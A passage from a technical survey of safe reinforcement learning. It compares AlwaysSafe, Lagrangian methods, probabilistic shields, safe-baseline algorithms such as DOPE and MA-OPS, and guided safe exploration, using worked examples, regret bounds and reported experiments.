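|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CMDP, 300 episodes | 67.2 | 42.6 | 210.5 |
| Factored CMDP, 10,000 episodes | about 12.5 | 12.5 | 200.8 |

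The totals for π_A agree with hand calculations. In the factored CMDP, it loses 0.02 per episode, or 200 over 10,000 episodes. The calculation for the simple CMDP assumes that an episode is equally likely to start in any of the three states. A policy without access to the state earns 2 per move on average, or 6 over the three moves the cost limit allows. The best safe policy earns about 6.67 by stopping right after the move worth 3. The difference adds up to 200 over 300 episodes.

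In the simple CMDP, the best bound was near 0.9, and anything from 0.7 to 0.9 did almost as well. A bound of 0.99 kept the agent on π_A for so long that it began to approach the best reward only after 100 episodes. In the factored CMDP, where π_A and the ground policy earn similar rewards, values from 0 to 0.8 worked best and the bound brought little benefit. Simão gives no principled way to choose the bound in advance.

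### When the limit helps the agent learn

Cliff walking takes place on a grid of 24 cells. The agent gets a reward of −1 for each move and −100 for falling off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. Separately, it incurs a cost of 2 in each cell beside the cliff and 1 in each cell of the next row. A nine-move path through that row costs 4 and an eleven-move path further out costs nothing. The best safe policy takes each path half the time, for an expected cost of 2 and a reward of −10.

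OptCMDP broke the limit for hundreds of episodes, while AlwaysSafe kept to it and also had a lower reward regret. Simão and colleagues attribute the lower regret to the cost limit, which keeps the agent away from the cliff and therefore from the worst rewards. But the cost depends on both coordinates, so the abstract model is the full model of the environment, and π_A and π_G are the same policy. AlwaysSafe therefore started with every transition probability and cost, while OptCMDP had to learn them. The experiment can't show how much of AlwaysSafe's advantage came from the cost limit rather than from this prior information.

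The taxi problem has a similar overlap between safety and reward, since a taxi without fuel can't deliver anyone. Its cost limit is zero, which rules out constraint tightening because βĉ is zero whatever β is. Simão therefore tested only π_A and AbsOptCMDP alongside the other baselines. π_A never ran out of fuel but did not find the best policy, because it doesn't take the passenger's location into account. The others learned to deliver the passenger but ran out of fuel in early episodes. AbsOptCMDP learned to avoid this and reached high rewards sooner than the rest.

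With a limit of zero, the ground policy can fail only in ground states that the optimistic model treats as unreachable. The main program gives zero occupancy to every costly action, and because the abstract model is exact, actions with positive occupancy lead only to groups where the plan has a cost-free action. In the states treated as unreachable, all occupancies are zero, so the formula for π_G gives 0/0 and the software must choose an action in some other way. If it used π_A's probabilities there, the cost would stay at zero without any test, and the taxi could still respond to its passenger in other states. Simão's experiments do not include this variant.

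The cost chain tests whether a safe agent still explores. The agent earns 0.05 whenever it resets to the beginning, so resetting at all 21 steps earns 1.05. A single reward of 1 lies at the far end, and the states along the way resemble the two-step example, with small rewards that sometimes come at a cost. Two versions of Q-learning failed to find the best policy. OptCMDP found it, but violated the cost limit in early episodes. π_α found it while keeping to the limit, so it remained optimistic about reward despite being cautious about cost.

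### The size of the linear program

None of these problems has more than a few hundred states. The number of variables and constraints in OptCMDP's linear program is of order S²HA, where S is the number of states, H the number of steps and A the number of actions. For the cost chain, with about 40 states, that is around 100,000. Adding one yes-or-no variable to the state doubles S and makes the program four times larger.

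The abstract model doesn't reduce this computation, because AlwaysSafe still plans over every ground state and adds the abstract occupancies. Computing π_α also requires solving both the main program and the worst-case program at each step of its search. To save time, the experiments computed a new policy only when the count for some state and action had doubled. In the thesis, Simão also assumed that the agent knows which states can follow each state. This removes many variables but requires knowledge beyond the abstract model.

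Efroni and colleagues expect linear programs of this kind to require too much computation when the state space is large, and Simão notes that a computer might not even be able to write the program down. For future work, Simão suggests approximating the program, restricting it to the most relevant states, or generating its constraints only as needed.

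## Lagrangian methods, shielding and safe baseline policies compared

Neither the AlwaysSafe paper nor Simão's thesis tests the algorithm against a Lagrangian method or a shield, so a comparison has to rely on definitions, small cases worked by hand and experiments from other papers.

| Method | Needed before training | Guarantee during training | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlwaysSafe | an exact abstract model | expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability | a few hundred states |
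| Lagrangian method | nothing | none in the basic version | neural networks, camera images |
| Shield | the safety dynamics, exact or sampled | a bounded chance of reaching an unsafe state, if the shield budgets risk over the whole episode | over 100,000 states |
| Safe baseline policy | a policy strictly below the limit, and its cost | as for AlwaysSafe, plus a bound on lost reward | small problems |

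### A price on cost

A Lagrangian method turns the cost limit into a price. It looks for the policy with the highest value of

L(π, λ) = V_R(π) − λ (V_C(π) − ĉ),

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. After running a policy, it adjusts the price with a step size η:

λ ← max{0, λ + η (V_C(π) − ĉ)}.

The Lagrange multiplier λ increases after a policy exceeds the cost limit and decreases after a policy stays below it. For any fixed λ, the agent solves an ordinary problem with the reward R − λC, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on.

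In the two-step example, action a in s10 is worth 1 − λ and action b is worth 0. Suppose the agent always finds the exact best policy for the current λ, which starts at 0, and η = 0.1. While λ is below 1, the agent takes a in s10, at an expected cost of 0.9, and each episode raises λ by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Each of the first 13 policies therefore has an expected cost nine times the limit. When λ reaches 1.04, the agent switches to b and its cost drops to zero. λ then falls by 0.01 per episode until it is below 1 and the agent takes a again, which raises λ by 0.08 in a single episode.

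From then on, one policy in nine violates the limit. The average cost is 0.9/9 = 0.1 and the average reward is 0.2. These averages match the best safe policy, although no policy in the sequence has those values. Over 5,000 episodes, 567 policies violate the limit and the constraint violation regret is about 454. A smaller step size would only prolong the initial run of violations. The best safe policy takes action a with probability 0.111, but a reward-maximising agent picks a single action unless λ is exactly 1, where every mixture scores the same. Yu and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2023 that showed this kind of oscillation.

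### Damping the multiplier

Practical Lagrangian methods change the policy gradually, which helps a great deal. Suppose the agent in the example takes a in s10 with probability 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/0.1)), so that its behaviour shifts smoothly as λ passes 1. The multiplier λ then rises towards 1.21 and the oscillation disappears. Every policy still violates the limit, because λ approaches its final value from below, but after 100 episodes the excess is less than 0.0001. The total excess cost is only about 12, since it always equals the change in λ divided by η. Most of it comes from the first dozen or so episodes, when λ is still too low.

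Liu and colleagues add pessimism instead. Their OptPess-PrimalDual algorithm replaces the limit ĉ with ĉ − εₖ in episode k, where εₖ shrinks roughly as 1/√k. It requires the cost of some strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself. They prove that the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, but they use the weaker, signed total, in which episodes below the limit offset those above it. By that measure, the oscillating agent above also has a bounded violation, of about 10. The margin εₖ used in the theory is also very large. In the two-step example with δ = 0.05, it is still about 27 after 5,000 episodes, though no policy can cost more than 2.

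Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to a widely used neural-network algorithm, and CPO, which instead restricts each policy update. Both seemed to learn the constraint, but neither found a high-reward policy in every task. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, found that the safety of such methods varied between environments, and that those that met the constraint often earned less reward as a result. Both papers compare Lagrangian methods with the authors' own shields, on tasks that allow failure in at most a few per cent of episodes. Such tasks are hard for a method that learns about danger mainly from failures.

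Lagrangian methods do not need anyone to write a safety model, and they run on problems far too large for AlwaysSafe's linear program. They also suit training in a simulator, where violations may not matter.

### How a shield blocks actions

A shield uses a safety model to decide which actions the agent may take in each state. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual computation. The designer writes a model containing only the variables that matter for safety, marks some of its states as unsafe and picks a threshold. For each state s and action a, software then computes

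risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (the lowest achievable chance of reaching an unsafe state from s′).

The shield allows actions whose risk is within the threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky ones. The learner can use any algorithm and has access to the full state.

The safety model used in shielding is similar to AlwaysSafe's abstract model. Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, connects shields to standard reinforcement learning tools and generates safety models for a family of grid worlds. For other problems, the user has to write the model, which can take considerable effort.

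A shield usually limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state, while a CMDP limits expected total cost. The two agree if the only cost is a cost of 1 that can occur at most once per episode. Otherwise they can differ widely. In a media streaming task, Bura and colleagues limit the expected number of times the agent uses a fast, expensive service to half the steps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar task with 40 steps, but allow at most a 0.001 probability of using the fast service more than 20 times. An agent that chooses the service by a fair coin flip at every step meets the limit on the expected number, but uses the fast service more than 20 times in about 44% of episodes.

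### Two cases that pull apart

In the taxi problem, where the cost limit is zero, a shield is better suited than AlwaysSafe's abstract policy, π_A. A designer can use the exact model of location and fuel to find the states from which the taxi can still avoid running out of fuel, then block every action that might lead to any other state. The learner can choose freely among the remaining actions and take the passenger into account, which π_A cannot do.

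Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They require failure to have probability zero and use a filter that intervenes only when an action could lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. An agent that learns optimally with such a filter gets as much long-run reward as the best safe policy. They define their filters on the original state space, which may be continuous, whereas designers usually compute shields on a finite abstraction. The argument also applies to the taxi because the taxi's abstract model is exact.

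In the two-step example, by contrast, taking *a* in s10 incurs the cost for certain, so its risk is 1 and any threshold below 1 blocks it. The agent then always takes *b* and earns 0.1, half of what the best safe policy earns. A threshold of 1 allows *a* every time, at an expected cost of 0.9. No fixed threshold produces the best safe policy, because that policy takes *a* only occasionally.

A fixed threshold can also be too lenient. Suppose each of ten steps offers an action with a 5% chance of immediate failure, and the agent can always avoid any further risk afterwards. A threshold of 5% allows the action every time, and an agent that always takes it fails in about 40% of episodes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that an earlier probabilistic shield, which AlwaysSafe's co-author Nils Jansen helped develop, has no formal guarantee and can violate safety in practice.

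### Spreading a risk budget over an episode

The 2025 shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues addresses both problems by attaching a "safety level" to each state. This is the highest probability of failure the agent may accept from that state, and it starts at the limit for the whole episode. With each action, the agent also chooses a safety level for every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current level. No level may be lower than the lowest probability of failure achievable from its state.

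This applies to the two-step example if incurring the cost counts as failure. The agent starts with a level of 0.1. If the safety model includes p = 0.9, the agent can assign a level of 0.111 to s10 and 0 to s11, because 0.9 × 0.111 ≈ 0.1. It then takes action a in s10 with probability 0.111, which is the best safe policy.

In AlwaysSafe's abstract model, s10 and s11 are one state, so both must have the same level, 0.1. The learner can take a with probability 0.1 in s10 and never in s11, for an expected cost of 0.09 and a reward of 0.19. This policy uses the same prior knowledge as π_A, has a higher reward than π_A's 0.18, and is safe for any value of p. Only the last 0.01 of reward requires data about p, which π_α can use but this shield cannot.

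Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe, and that the best allowed policy is also the best safe policy if the shield uses exact risks from the full model. They compute the risks by repeatedly updating each state's value from its neighbours, which scales better than a linear program. Their largest test was a version of Pac-Man whose safety model had over 100,000 states even without the coins. The agent had to avoid the ghost with 99% probability over up to 1,000 steps, and it met this limit throughout training.

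### Learning the safety dynamics

Shields need correct transition probabilities, just as π_A does. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities from samples and put a confidence interval around each one, much like AlwaysSafe's uncertainty set. They then compute the shield for the worst case within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true values, every policy that the shield allows is safe in the real environment.

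They still need some prior knowledge. The samples come from a simulator or from earlier data, and the method has to sample every action in every state, including dangerous ones. Samples alone can't prove that a transition is impossible. After 100 tries without a crash, a 95% interval for a single transition includes crash probabilities up to 3.6%. The designer therefore has to supply either the list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that can occur.

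The experiments used 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. With too few, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement. With somewhat more, the robust shields were safe but cautious, and with many samples their rewards came close to those of a shield built from the true model. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward but frequently broke the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to measure small failure rates, so the theorem is better evidence of the robust shields' safety than the measured rates.

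Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that their shield comes close to the best safe reward, but only if the sequence of abstract states and actions reveals the full state. The two-step example fails this condition because s10 and s11 look identical in the abstract model. When the condition fails, an optimal policy might take risks in one hidden state but not in another, and the shield can't certify such a policy without knowing how likely each state is.

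RECREG needs no simulator, but it is less safe early in training. It trains a backup policy whose only objective is to avoid failure. Whenever the main policy proposes an action, RECREG checks the risk of taking that action and following the backup policy afterwards. If the risk exceeds the allowance for the current step, the backup policy acts instead. The allowances for all steps add up to no more than the limit for the episode.

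Goodall and Belardinelli describe three versions of RECREG. The first is given the transition probabilities and is safe from the first episode. The second estimates them while learning, and its safety guarantee holds only after the agent has tried every action in every state on the order of (H*/ε′)² S log(SA/δ) times. Here H* is the number of steps within which danger must become apparent, and ε′ is the allowed model error. For S = 100 states, A = 4 actions, H* = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 900 million tries of each action in each state, ignoring constant factors. The third version learns the risks directly, without a model, and is guaranteed to be safe only in the limit.

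RECREG would do badly in the two-step example. Taking a in s10 has a risk of 1, so the backup policy always steps in and the reward is 0.1. But given the true probabilities, RECREG earned more reward than the 2025 shield on all four of the larger tasks that Goodall and Belardinelli tried, including 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. They attribute this to the 2025 shield's action space, which grows quickly because the agent has to choose safety levels as well as actions. In the Atari game Seaquest, a neural-network version of RECREG had a low violation rate and earned more reward than a Lagrangian method built on the same learning algorithm. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

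### Starting from a known safe policy

OptPess-LP and DOPE keep the CMDP's limit on expected cost, but replace the abstract model with one policy known to be strictly safe. OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, runs that baseline policy until it has enough data to consider others. It then adds an uncertainty penalty to every estimated cost and an uncertainty bonus to every estimated reward, and looks for the policy with the highest reward whose penalised cost is within the limit. The penalty is large enough to cover errors in both costs and transitions, so any policy within the limit is safe with high probability.

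Bura and colleagues found that OptPess-LP's penalty kept it on the baseline policy for very long periods. Their algorithm, DOPE, uses a smaller penalty and also lets the planner choose optimistic transitions, as OptCMDP does. It runs the baseline policy for a number of episodes of order S²AH⁴/(ĉ − c_b)², where c_b is the baseline's expected cost. This number grows quickly as the margin ĉ − c_b shrinks. In the two-step example, the policy that always takes b has a margin of 0.1, and the formula gives 115,200 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

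Bura and colleagues also compared AlwaysSafe with the baseline methods on a version of the three-state problem in which staying has a cost of 1 and moving has a cost of 0. OptPess-LP, DOPE, π_T and π_α all had zero constraint violation regret. DOPE learned fastest, and π_α lost less reward than π_T. But the algorithms started with different information: AlwaysSafe had its abstract model, while DOPE and OptPess-LP had a baseline policy that Bura and colleagues computed from the full CMDP, using a fifth of the real limit. That policy gave DOPE a comfortable margin of 2.4, and the formula gives about 4,050 episodes for that margin.

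The media streaming test leaves out AlwaysSafe on the grounds that it is limited to factored CMDPs, but the definition of a cost-model-irrelevant abstraction doesn't require a factored CMDP. In the streaming task the cost depends only on the action, so an abstract model with a single state would have been enough.

An abstract model can also supply the baseline policy. In the two-step example, planning in the abstract model with half the limit gives a policy that takes action a with probability 0.05 and has an expected cost of exactly 0.05. DOPE could start from this policy and would then have the bound on lost reward that AlwaysSafe lacks. A baseline policy can't supply an abstract model, because knowing the cost of one policy isn't enough to work out the cost of others. Baseline methods also can't handle a limit of zero, as in the taxi problem, because the baseline must cost less than the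 limit and no policy has a negative cost.

### Better bounds from the same assumption

Later work has tightened the bounds on how much reward baseline methods can lose. DOPE's regret bound is of order H³S√(AK)/(ĉ − c_b), up to logarithmic factors, where H is the episode length. Yu and colleagues reduce H³ to H^2.5 by estimating more tightly how far errors in the transition probabilities can change a policy's cost. When the margin ĉ − c_b grows in proportion to H, their bound has the best possible dependence on H.

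All these bounds get worse as the baseline's margin shrinks, even if much safer policies exist. Zuo and Stradi remove most of this dependence with MA-OPS, an algorithm that first searches for a policy with a larger margin, without breaking the limit, and then uses it as the new baseline. If d is the original margin and ρ the largest margin any policy can have, the regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), ignoring other factors. They prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on d and ρ. In the two-step example, a baseline with a cost of 0.09 has d = 0.01, while ρ = 0.1, so the term that grows with K is a tenth of what it would be with d in place of ρ.

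MA-OPS uses a mixing rule from earlier work as an alternative to constraint tightening. When the data place p between 0.8 and 1.0, π_G fails AlwaysSafe's test with a worst-case cost of 0.125. The mixing rule runs π_G with probability 0.8 and the baseline that always takes b with probability 0.2. This lowers the worst-case cost to 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 and gives a true expected reward of 0.19, the same as the best tightened policy, without requiring a search. The agent draws one of the two policies for the whole episode, so the guarantee holds on average over that draw, and π_G may still exceed the limit when it is drawn.

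An agent with neither a model nor a safe policy has to accept some violations. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a limit on each step's cost, and bounds the total violation by a term that grows as √K.

### Training a guide where mistakes are harmless

Simão, Jansen and Spaan later worked on how to obtain the safe policy. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão et al., 2023), they train a "safe guide" in a controlled environment, such as a laboratory or simulator, where violations do no harm. The guide has no information about the task the agent will later face. It learns to keep its cost within the limit while visiting as many different states as possible, and it receives a bonus for large changes of state.

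The guide then collects the first data in the real environment, where violations count. A second policy, the student, learns the actual task from this data. The student imitates the guide at first and becomes more independent as it becomes safer. The agent switches between the two policies.

Yang and colleagues train the guide with SAC-Lagrangian, which they say may be unsafe while learning. That is acceptable in the controlled environment, and the method lets them use neural networks and continuous states. They no longer need a written abstract model, but the controlled environment has to reproduce the real costs and whatever determines them. Formally, real states that correspond to the same state in the controlled environment must have the same expected future cost for every action, under every policy. If this holds and the cost limit in the controlled environment is no higher than the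 real limit, any policy that is safe in the controlled environment is also safe in the real environment. This theorem covers the guide if its training succeeded, but not the student, which can react to things the guide never observes, such as the position of a goal.
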